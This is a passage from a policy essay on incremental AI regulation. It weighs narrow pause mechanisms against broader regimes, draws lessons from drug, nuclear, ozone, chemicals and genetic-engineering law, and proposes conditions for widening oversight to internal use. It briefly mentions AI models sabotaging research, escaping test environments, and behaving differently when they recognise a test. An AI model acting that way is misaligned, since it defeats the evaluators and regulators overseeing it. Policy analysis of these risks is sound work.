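Officials could learn different things from a government mechanism. Carpenter suggests starting with light duties, such as registering models, and using them to learn how to write better rules. Officials could find out how good developers' information is, how much each extra question costs to answer, and how much they learn from it. They could also count the developers caught breaking the rules, which would give a minimum for the true number of violators.

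Regulators don't learn these things automatically. Even in medicine, according to research that Carpenter cites, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after a group of drugs won approval. An AI law would need to require developers to publish what happened after each pause, and it would need to make someone responsible for reading those reports.

Governments might also be able to learn most of this without stopping any models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build strong institutions now and decide later how strictly to regulate. Governments would protect whistleblowers, build up their own testing, set voluntary standards for protecting weights, and require developers to report information. Winter and Bullock say this would cost taxpayers money but barely burden companies. They add that hiring and training competent staff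 takes a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have nobody ready to deal with it.

A testing programme is a serious rival to the narrow mechanism, because optimists and pessimists about AI could both support it. But it wouldn't test the power to pause. The order on Fable 5 revealed that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality and that officials had no standard for lifting a suspension. A testing programme would probably have revealed neither. Governments could learn some of these lessons more easily from drills in which a developer agreed to suspend a model inside the company for a day and then had to prove to officials that it did.

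Supporters of starting small also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Carpenter thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules. Pharmaceutical companies, laboratories and regulators have organised themselves around the drug approval system over decades, and AI has nothing similar yet. If a first rule works badly, a legislature could still drop it.

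Suppose a rule costs $3 billion a year, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, the rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year. A permanent rule would then lose $1 billion a year on average, or $10 billion over ten years. But suppose legislators will know after one year whether the danger is real, and will repeal the rule if it isn't. They still expect to lose $1 billion in the first year, but they have a 20% chance of gaining $7 billion a year for the next nine years. The expected gain over the ten years is $11.6 billion.

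However, if legislators would learn the same thing without the rule, they could wait a year and then decide, which would be worth $12.6 billion. Option value therefore favours starting now only if legislators would learn something from running the mechanism that they would not learn by waiting, or if the first year could bring irreversible harm.

Carpenter himself warns that reversibility "should not be assumed", and that the most severe risks may create conditions that are hard to escape. Repealing a law would not recall model weights that have already been published. The law may also become harder to repeal than expected, because companies that have paid to comply will want their smaller rivals to pay too.

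The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on knowledge, and some of it counts against the argument. The order on Fable 5 led many cybersecurity experts to ask the government to back down. A badly run first mechanism could make the second step harder, particularly if most of its early pauses were false alarms.

### Whether a first step leads to a second

Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to matter mainly by leading to policy. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how this might happen. Companies first try out their own policies. Governments and industry then agree on common goals, the practices that work spread, and legislators finally make them compulsory and perhaps add to them. By the time a practice becomes law, there is evidence that companies can follow it and that it doesn't backfire. Aviation followed roughly this path,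 he says. He was writing from the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all released safety frameworks or updates around that time.

Wildeford thinks voluntary practice can have legal effects even before a legislature acts. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, a developer that skipped the test and caused a disaster would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care. This gives even a reluctant company a reason to follow the others, although a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

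He also gives many of the arguments against his own view. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in 2025. Companies that keep such promises can lose customers to those that don't. The path also assumes that society survives its failures and learns from them, which may not be true of AI. In February 2026, a year after he wrote, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, another example of a company moving backwards along this path.

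People who have worked on if-then commitments disagree about how much they have achieved. Critics say that no American law makes a pause depend on what a model can do, and that the idea took up years of skilled work that could have gone into liability, licensing or explaining the danger to politicians. Defenders reply that California's law and the European code of practice both borrow from company policies, while campaigns for an immediate halt have produced nothing comparable. Both sides are right about the record so far, since the laws borrow the testing and paperwork from those policies but mostly leave out the pause.

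California's experience is the closest thing to a comparison of broad and narrow first attempts. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages. It failed in 2024. A year later the state passed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Supporters of small steps can say that the narrow bill succeeded where the broad one had failed, but their opponents can reply that the fight over the broad bill made the narrow one look moderate. One case isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

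A narrow law is easier to pass, but that doesn't show that it leads to a full regime. Suppose Congress has a 15% chance of passing a full regime in time if there is no narrow law. A campaign for a narrow law has a 40% chance of success, and if it fails, the chance of a full regime stays at 15%. If a narrow law would raise that chance to 25%, the campaign lifts the overall chance from 15% to 19%. If a narrow law would lower it to 5%, the campaign cuts the overall chance to 11%. How easily the narrow law passes affects the size of the change but not its direction.

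There are good reasons to fear that a first AI law would make further ones less likely. Politicians who have passed one may feel they have dealt with the issue. Companies could help write the law and then point to their compliance whenever someone asked for more. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, warn that checking models one at a time could produce "safety-washing or regulatory capture", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Capture means that the regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates. They think nobody can reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so official approval would reassure people without making them safer.

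Anthropic's proposals show how a first step can shrink. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models over four kinds of risk. The company's October draft bill left out automated research and allowed a stop only for near-term risks. It would also have overridden certain state laws. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, noted that this was the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted. Companies often ask for less in a bill than in an essay because they want the bill to pass. But a first law that sets a high bar for stopping a model and prevents states from setting a lower one is a step in the wrong direction.

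Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since asked for much more, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and has said that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary measures over time. He wants states to remain largely free to go further. Bullock doubts that the company will back this up. As a test, he proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Anthropic's response would be useful evidence about whether incumbents help to widen a regime or use a small one to hold back a bigger one.

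Until there is more evidence of this kind, whether to believe the premise depends mostly on how one thinks politics works. The wording of the first law probably matters more than its breadth. A law that covers only biological weapons but leaves states free to act, and requires Congress to vote within a year on adding other risks, is more likely to grow than one that covers three risks and overrides the states.

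### How far AI moves between steps

Even if each step leads to the next, the steps may be too slow to keep up with AI progress. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, gives a rough way to check this. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow 8-fold during a 12-month step and 64-fold during a 24-month step.

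| Doubling time | Rise during a 12-month step | Rise during a 24-month step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3-fold | about 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

The lowest of the three horizons that METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours. An 8-fold rise would bring that to about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks, and a 64-fold rise to about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks. If Congress waited for Trump's term to end, more than two years from now, it would be writing its first law for models that could work alone for months. Amodei worried in June that policymakers' early actions were already at least a year behind.

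Suppose models become seriously dangerous when their horizon reaches a month of skilled work, about 160 hours. Reaching that from 11.3 hours takes just under four doublings, or about 15 months, which is enough time for one 12-month step but not two. Wiblin has a similar worry. He thinks growing evidence suggests that AI companies could fully automate their own research as soon as 2027, and that this would speed up progress further.

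These numbers are much less certain than they look. The highest of METR's three estimates for the same model was about 24 times the lowest. If task length doubles every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, so nobody can place the starting point to within a year. The tasks are also mostly technical, with results that are easy to score. A model that completes half of them may be far too unreliable for a long attack, in which one mistake can alert the victim. A model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. How much it can help with a biological weapon depends on what it knows about pathogens, which may improve faster or slower than its ability to do long tasks. The trend could also slow if computing power becomes scarce, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

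Still, the calculation helps identify which kinds of steps are too slow. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been in committee for 15 months. If every extension of the regime needs its own act of Congress, there may be time for only one or two. But agencies reportedly met the June executive order's 60-day deadline for a testing framework, and the horizon would rise by only about 40% in that time, so steps an agency can take on its own might keep up. Winter and Bullock recommend legal definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute, for much the same reason.

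This means the first law can start with narrow coverage, but it needs to give an agency the power to add risks and stages of development later, within limits that courts can enforce. That makes the law harder to pass, because companies will object to powers whose eventual reach they can't predict. An agency could also use the same flexibility to weaken the rules, and Carpenter finds no evidence that regulation moves in one direction over time.

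### Halting or banning first

Some critics accept that politics is slow and conclude that small steps are a mistake. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the research institute MIRI, argue that AI far more capable than people could arrive within years, that learning to control it may take decades, and that building it before then would probably cause human extinction. They want a worldwide halt to frontier development until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely.

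If Barnett and Scher are right that the research could take decades, the narrow mechanism would gain too little time. Ten pauses of three months each would delay a developer by two and a half years, but the research might take 20. No developer could meet a release condition that required showing the system was safe, because nobody would know how to show it. They support measures against urgent threats, such as shutting down a rogue AI system, but call these insufficient without the ability to maintain a halt for a long time.

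Yet they too propose a first step. They admit that there isn't yet enough political will for a halt, so for now they ask for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Countries could build it without agreeing on when to use it, or even on how dangerous AI is. They also expect it to help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI, and that a government might abuse the power to impose one.

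The disagreement is therefore partly about what to build first. A national mechanism could contribute to an off switch if it required officials to know where the largest computing clusters were and let them order training to stop. A mechanism that only blocked the release of products would contribute very little, because a company could keep building more capable models for its own use. Anyone who thinks the MIRI researchers might be right has a reason to prefer a first mechanism that covers training. Other countries would still have to take part, and each would need some way to check that the rest had stopped.

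The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced development until federal rules were in place, and ban superintelligence permanently. Unlike the incremental approach, it wouldn't require legislators to design a full regime while the technology was changing, or let models become many times more capable between steps. Common Dreams reports Sanders's argument that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The idea is also easy to explain, and Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan after a serious incident.

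Some opponents of an early pause say that pausing in 2023 would have prevented hardly any danger, because the models were weak. Some supporters concede that a short pause then would have achieved little directly, and say its main value would have been in making later pauses more likely. This is the same incremental argument, except that the first step is a general pause instead of a narrow one. There is no more evidence for this version than for the narrow one.

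The bill's most obvious problem is getting enough votes. It would almost certainly face a veto, and 11 Republican senators are much less likely to support a ban than a rule about stolen weights. An American pause would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing it. Supporters can reply that Congress may take up the bill after a disaster even if it has little chance today, and that having it ready doesn't hurt the narrow bill's chances. That is probably true unless the two bills compete for the same few Republican votes.

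A ban would still require detection. Developers could keep making progress below the bill's training threshold as their methods improved. To enforce the permanent ban, someone would have to recognise a superintelligent system before it was finished, which is harder than finding out whether a model can help an amateur make a known pathogen.

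## How safety regimes in other fields widened or stalled

The argument for starting small assumes that narrow mechanisms tend to grow. AI regulation is too young to test this assumption, but governments have been starting small with medicines, nuclear material and other hazards for more than a century. Some of these regimes widened, others stalled for decades, and the rules on genetic engineering became narrower as researchers learned more.

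### American drug law

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the US government act against mislabelled or impure drugs but did not require manufacturers to submit any information before selling a drug. Officials had to prove a label false before they could take the drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). After the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure, Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where officials could show that the seller intended to defraud people, which was hard to prove. A former shirt salesman sold horsetail extract as a treatment for diabetes, and a jury found in his favour even though the government produced the death certificates of people who had taken it.

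In 1933 the FDA recommended replacing the food and drug law it enforced, and a bill went to the Senate. FDA staff toured the country with an exhibition of products that showed the law's shortcomings, but the bill stalled. In the fall of 1937, 107 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the manufacturer had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a term reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

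In 1938, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA didn't act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically. The American AI Security Act has a similar default. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sleeping pill thalidomide. The FDA had 60 days to respond, and its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In Western Europe, thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects.

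Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen the FDA had stalled until the public learned about thalidomide in 1962, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology. That October Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The disaster determined when Congress acted, but earlier work shaped much of what it passed. The effectiveness rule, for example, owed more to Kefauver's earlier hearings than to thalidomide, whose main problem was safety.

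The 1962 standard also applied to older drugs. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of whether 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone worked. The two main expansions, in 1938 and 1962, had taken 32 and 24 years. Later changes tightened some rules and loosened others. Since 1987, people with life-threatening illnesses have been able to get some promising drugs before companies have finished collecting the evidence.

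### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections used to check whether a country is diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, began applying safeguards with a single research reactor in Japan in 1959. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency used that experience to draft general rules. In 1961 its board approved a system for small reactors, with a review due after two years.

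The agency extended the system to large reactors in 1965, plants that reprocess used fuel in 1966, and plants that make new fuel in 1968. It took these steps because more countries were building reactors and other nuclear plants, not because of a disaster. The countries that supplied the plants wanted someone to check how buyers used them.

The next step, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was much larger. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA had to rewrite its rules, because until then a country could legitimately keep some material outside the system. Nearly 50 countries worked out the new rules in 82 meetings, finishing in March 1971, and the agency published them in 1972.

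Inspectors still mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq, which had a full safeguards agreement, had been secretly developing nuclear weapons. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection, but this power was of little use because the agency had no detector that could find undeclared sites and didn't know where to look.

The agency could introduce some measures under existing agreements, such as unannounced inspections and testing for traces of nuclear material at declared sites. Others needed new legal authority, including access to places a country had not declared as nuclear facilities. The board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for this second group, in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq and 38 years after the first reactor.

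Each country then had to accept the protocol separately. The board had approved 46 of these agreements by December 1999, according to the IAEA, and 136 were in force by 2020. Joining is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can stay out. Carlson and colleagues think the agency was fortunate to have about 20 years to develop its methods before the violations of the 1990s were discovered.

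### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with modest limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the original text, set out in UNEP's *Article 2*, countries would freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless countries voted to stop it, which required a two-thirds majority that also accounted for two thirds of consumption.

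The protocol also had a procedure for tightening limits further:

1. Experts regularly assess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs.
2. Governments circulate proposals at least six months before a meeting.
3. They try to agree by consensus. As a last resort, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided that its members accounted for at least half of total consumption.
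4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

Governments used the procedure almost immediately. In London in June 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the London decision was in force by March 7, 1991, just over eight months after the meeting.

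Adding new chemicals was slower, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1990 amendment took 25 months to come into force. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments proposed adding HFCs to the protocol in 2009 and agreed to do so in 2016.

The procedure was only one reason for this speed. By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making them. Companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. The voting rules also changed, and a contested decision now needs majorities of both developing and developed countries. Every country has ratified the protocol, according to UNEP (2018).

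### The nuclear test bans

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could detect most underground explosions, but they couldn't always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets had offered three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that neither leader seemed to feel politically secure enough to propose it.

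The three governments instead agreed in ten days to ban tests everywhere except underground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed no inspectors. It also ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout they caused, a major benefit for public health.

But the treaty did little to slow weapons development. To win the American military's support, President Kennedy's administration had to accept conditions on continued testing. Burr and Montford (2003) say in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the treaty made underground tests routine, and Gerber (2023) points out in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that these tests increased. Fallout had driven much of the opposition to testing, and public pressure for a full ban weakened once the explosions moved underground.

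The treaty was also hard to amend, because any of the three original powers could block a change. The United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal to extend it to underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The superpowers had agreed in the 1970s to limit the size of underground explosions, but President Carter tried and failed to negotiate a full ban later that decade. The talks that produced a full ban began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had voluntarily stopped testing. The talks, held in Geneva, failed to reach the required consensus in August 1996, according to Hall (2026) in *30 years later*. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September, 33 years after the partial treaty.

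The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, although 179 countries have ratified it. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Any one of the nine countries can block the treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States and China among them, along with Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

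The treaty has still accomplished more than one might expect from a treaty that hasn't taken effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network also operates provisionally. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. This is now a problem because the United States accuses China of a very small test in 2020, and the available data can't settle the matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests.

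This history suggests that solving the most visible part of a problem can make the rest harder to solve. It doesn't show that the partial treaty prevented a comprehensive one in 1963, because the negotiators had already failed to agree on inspections. An AI law that covered public releases but not internal use could likewise make internal use harder to regulate. Users would see fewer alarming products, while companies continued developing more dangerous models internally.

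### American chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 stalled for different reasons. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could generally go ahead if the agency didn't act in time. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a safety review.

The EPA could order companies to test an existing chemical, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. Officials therefore often needed evidence of danger before they could order the tests that might provide it. By 2005 the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

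The EPA also had to show that any restriction was the least burdensome way to deal with a risk. It spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. More than two decades passed before the agency tried again to ban an existing chemical under the same power.

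Congress reformed the law in 2016, after 40 years. No single disaster prompted the reform. Several states had passed their own chemical laws, the European Union had begun requiring companies to provide safety data, American manufacturers wanted a more uniform national system, and environmental groups wanted a stronger EPA. The resulting compromise gave the EPA more power and limited states' freedom to regulate chemicals the EPA was reviewing.

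Under the reformed law, the EPA can order tests without first showing a risk, and it must make a safety decision on each new chemical before a company can sell it. It must also evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority ones under review at a time. The exemption granted in 1976 created a backlog that the reform can only slowly reduce. If each review takes three and a half years and the agency does only the minimum, it will need about 175 years to evaluate 1,000 chemicals. An AI law that exempted every model already on the market would create a similar problem, and for models with published weights a later review might come too late to matter.

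### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

Genetic engineering went through something close to a full detection-and-pause cycle. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. They wanted the pause to last until researchers understood the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

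In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

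The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most of the work with ordinary laboratory precautions. Experts had concluded that the weakened bacteria used in most experiments were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists also tested one of the original fears by exposing mice in a high-security laboratory to bacteria carrying DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

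The NIH could revise the guidelines without asking Congress, where several bills to regulate the research had failed. This made it easier to relax the rules when the evidence changed. But the NIH funded the research it supervised, and its guidelines did not bind companies using their own money. Critics argue that commercial competition, as well as the science, influenced the decision to relax the rules. Although the system narrowed as the rules were relaxed, it widened in the 1980s when the NIH's advisory committee began reviewing proposals for gene therapy in people.

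### What separated growth from stalling

| Case | Time between main steps | What prompted later steps | Regular review | Permanent staff | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | 32 and 24 years | Deaths in 1937, then thalidomide | No | Yes | Sometimes, other drugs |
| Nuclear safeguards | 2 to 7 years until 1972, then 25 | New reactors, a treaty, then Iraq's hidden programme | Yes, in the 1961 rules | Yes | Little need, since peaceful use could continue |
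| Montreal Protocol | 3 and 2 years for CFC limits | Scientific evidence and better substitutes | Yes | Small secretariat and expert panels | Yes |
| Nuclear test bans | 33 years, and the second treaty is not in force | The end of the Cold War | No effective one | None under the 1963 treaty | Underground tests |
| US chemicals law | 40 years | State and European rules | Not for existing chemicals | Yes | For some uses |
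| Genetic engineering rules | 2 years until the first major relaxation | Evidence of lower risk, and perhaps commercial pressure | Yes | Yes | Safer strains of bacteria |

The clearest pattern is that when the rules provided for a review, the next main step came within two to four years. Without one it usually took 24 to 40 years, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought about the 1972 safeguards more quickly. This doesn't prove that reviews speed things up, since governments may be more willing to schedule one when they already expect to do more. Still, the Montreal Protocol offers a comparison within one regime, because governments could tighten limits on listed chemicals much faster than they could add new ones.

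Disasters helped most when someone had already drafted a response. The FDA had been asking for a new law for four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people, and Senator Kefauver had spent years on his drug-law proposals before the thalidomide scandal. But several regimes widened without deaths. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was enough to change nuclear inspections, and manufacturers' dislike of conflicting rules helped to reform US chemicals law.

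A permanent staff can notice gaps and argue for closing them, as the FDA did in 1933 and the IAEA did after 1991. Nobody had that job under the 1963 test ban. Even with thousands of employees, the EPA made little progress on existing chemicals because the law put the burden of proof on the agency. The 1962 drug law and the 2016 chemicals law each ended a system that let products go on sale if officials had not acted in time.

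Substitutes made CFCs cheaper to give up, which helped governments phase them out completely. Underground testing was a substitute for atmospheric testing that still let governments develop new weapons, so it made the treaty banning atmospheric tests easier to sign and the next treaty less urgent. A substitute helps a regime widen only if it removes the danger rather than moving it. When an AI model is paused, using an older, safer model instead would remove the danger, while secretly using the paused model internally would only move it.

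### How much these cases can tell us about AI

Six cases chosen with their outcomes already known can't show how often narrow regimes grow. A different selection might include more regimes that were repealed or forgotten. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. For example, the Montreal Protocol had regular reviews, good substitutes, strong scientific evidence and a few large producers, and any of these might have mattered most.

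Waiting for deaths before tightening the rules is also a poor plan for AI. The Elixir killed 107 people before Congress acted, and the damage stopped once officials had recovered the remaining bottles. An engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system might kill far more people and be much harder to stop. The discovery of Iraq's programme is a more encouraging precedent, because governments acted on evidence of a dangerous failure before anyone had used the weapons. AI companies have already had incidents of this kind, including the Hugging Face breach.

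Even the fastest of these regimes may have been too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol governments took about 33 months to move from their first limits to a full phase-out. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 300-fold in that time. It would grow about 4-fold in the eight months that the London decision took to come into force. Few people would trust the trend to hold for 33 months, but even a much slower one would leave regulators far behind.

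Scientists could also measure the hazards more directly in the cases that moved fastest, by sampling the air above Antarctica for ozone and by exposing mice to modified bacteria in a sealed laboratory. AI developers can run comparable experiments for some dangers, such as hacking, but not yet reliably for loss of control, because a model, unlike bacteria or CFCs, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

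## When and how to widen the regime

A first law can include the conditions for its own expansion. Past regimes that scheduled a review were usually the quickest to take their next step, so legislators have a reason to write these conditions before companies and officials get used to the narrow version. Suppose a country's first law covers only the five largest developers and lets officials pause the release of any of their models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The law could expand in four directions inside that country.

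| Direction | What it adds | What officials must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| More risks | Protection against dangers that the first tests ignore, such as hacking | Tests, triggers and release conditions for each new risk |
| Earlier stages | Protection during internal use, then during training | Most of the mechanism, starting with a detector inside the company |
| More developers | Fewer places to build a dangerous model without review | A way to find the developers, cheaper tests and a larger staff |
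| Stronger powers | Orders that a reluctant developer can't ignore | Standards of evidence, hearings and appeals |

Adding a risk to the regime leaves the power to pause mostly unchanged, because an order to stop a model works the same way whatever the risk. Detection is harder. A biological test can't show whether a model can break into a company network, so officials would need a new test, trigger and standard for resuming work. They could borrow UK AISI's simulated networks to test for hacking, but they would have much less to draw on for loss of control.

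Extending the regime from release to internal use or training requires larger changes. Before a release, a developer can often end a pause by adding a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. A classifier does little to stop a model in internal use that might sabotage research or leave its test environment, so the condition for ending a pause has to cover containment and monitoring. Covering training is harder still. There may be no finished model to test, so officials would have to rely on checkpoints, results from the previous model and the security of the developer's computers.

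These steps also multiply the work. If five developers each produce four versions a year, and officials check each version for one risk at one stage, the officials do 20 checks a year. With ten developers, two risks and two stages, they would do 160. An agency that widened its checks in all three ways at once without hiring anyone would soon fall behind, and under a law like the American AI Security Act, models would then go on sale unchecked.

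### Three kinds of expansion condition

Legislators can make a step depend on how well the mechanism has worked, on what AI models can do, or on the calendar.

The main measures of how well the mechanism has worked are how many dangerous models the tests missed, how many pauses proved unnecessary, how long it took to stop a model after it was flagged, and how often developers obeyed. A missed danger can be a reason to widen the regime or to wait, depending on why it was missed. If officials tested a model and wrongly cleared it, they need a better test before they take on more work. If the harm came from a model they had no right to test, such as one in internal use, that is a reason to widen the regime. A law should therefore require officials to publish the reason for each miss.

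A good record may also reflect very few cases. Suppose four dangerous models come up in a year and officials catch them all. A test that catches only half of dangerous models would still catch all four about one time in 16. Officials could get better evidence by planting cases. For example, a developer could secretly train a harmless but equally difficult skill into some of the models it submits. If testers found the skill in all 30 of 30 such models, their miss rate would probably be below 10%.

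A capability condition widens the regime when models can do something new, regardless of how well the mechanism has worked so far. Some companies' own thresholds could serve as this condition. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If a law had extended the regime to internal use once a company met that threshold, officials would have immediately gained the power to pause Anthropic's internal use. But Anthropic might then have been slower to say it had met the threshold.

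If the regime widens on a set date, nobody has to prove or admit anything first, but legislators have to guess how fast AI will move. Companies can lobby to postpone the date, but they have to ask for the delay openly, whereas they can dispute a test result in private for months.

Officials should use model capabilities and dates to decide when to take each step, and the mechanism's record mainly to decide how. If the timing depended on that record, a badly run regime would stay small while models became more dangerous. If a dangerous ability appears before officials have a reliable test for it, they can start with a cruder rule that doesn't need one, such as a fixed waiting period.

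### From pausing releases to pausing internal use

Suppose the first law has been running for a year, and the next step would let officials pause internal use as well. Legislators might set six conditions, with numbers like these:

| Condition | Threshold | How someone could game it | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few missed dangers | Testers find at least 28 of 30 planted skills | The developer plants skills that are easy to find | An outside body chooses the skills |
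| Few false alarms | At most half of the pauses longer than two weeks prove unnecessary | Officials avoid flagging borderline models | Reviewers re-examine a sample of the models that officials cleared |
| Quick pauses | Access ends within 24 hours of a flag in nine of ten drills | The developer prepares for the drill, or officials record the flag late | Surprise drills, timed from the first alert |
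| Good compliance | Developers have reported at least 95% of the serious incidents that inspectors find | A developer classes serious incidents as minor | Inspectors sample the full logs |
| A new capability | A model makes its developer's research 50% faster | The developer chooses a flattering measure | Outside evaluators measure the speed-up |
| A date | Two years after the law takes effect | Companies lobby for a delay, or start using models early to claim an exemption | The law covers models already in use |

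Officials could begin pausing internal use when the mechanism had met the first four conditions, when a model had reached the capability in the fifth, or on the set date, whichever came first. If the capability or the date came first, the law could limit officials to seven-day pauses until the mechanism had met the first four conditions.

Because the regime widens only when developers comply, a developer that dislikes the next step could delay it by breaking the rules. Inspections can't fix this flaw in the compliance condition, but the date limits how long the delay can last. The law could also treat poor compliance as a reason to widen the regime sooner, at least for the developer responsible.

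The capability condition is the hardest to measure because nobody can directly observe how fast research would have gone without the model. Anthropic has relied partly on surveys of its own staff. Evaluators could give similar tasks to teams with and without the model, but this would take weeks, and the tasks might not represent the company's most important research.

### When to narrow the regime

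A law should also state when its scope would shrink. Otherwise, officials will spend time on risks that turned out to be small, and people who might have accepted a trial will oppose what looks like a permanent expansion.

A clean record isn't enough to justify dropping a risk from the regime. If officials check 60 models and find none dangerous, as many as 5% (3 divided by 60) of such models could still be dangerous, which is far too many if the danger is a pandemic. A developer could also get a clean record by submitting dozens of weak models. Officials should want evidence that explains why the danger is lower, like the evidence in early genetic engineering that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. For AI, this might be proof that software companies had repaired the flaws a model could exploit, or that an ability gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get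 from a search engine.

If a test often gives false alarms, officials should try improving it or shortening the pauses it triggers before they remove the risk from the regime. If they do remove it, they should keep requiring incident reports and be able to restore the power to pause within days. They can't restore that power over models with published weights, so the law should require stronger evidence before exempting those models.

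### Amodei's five principles

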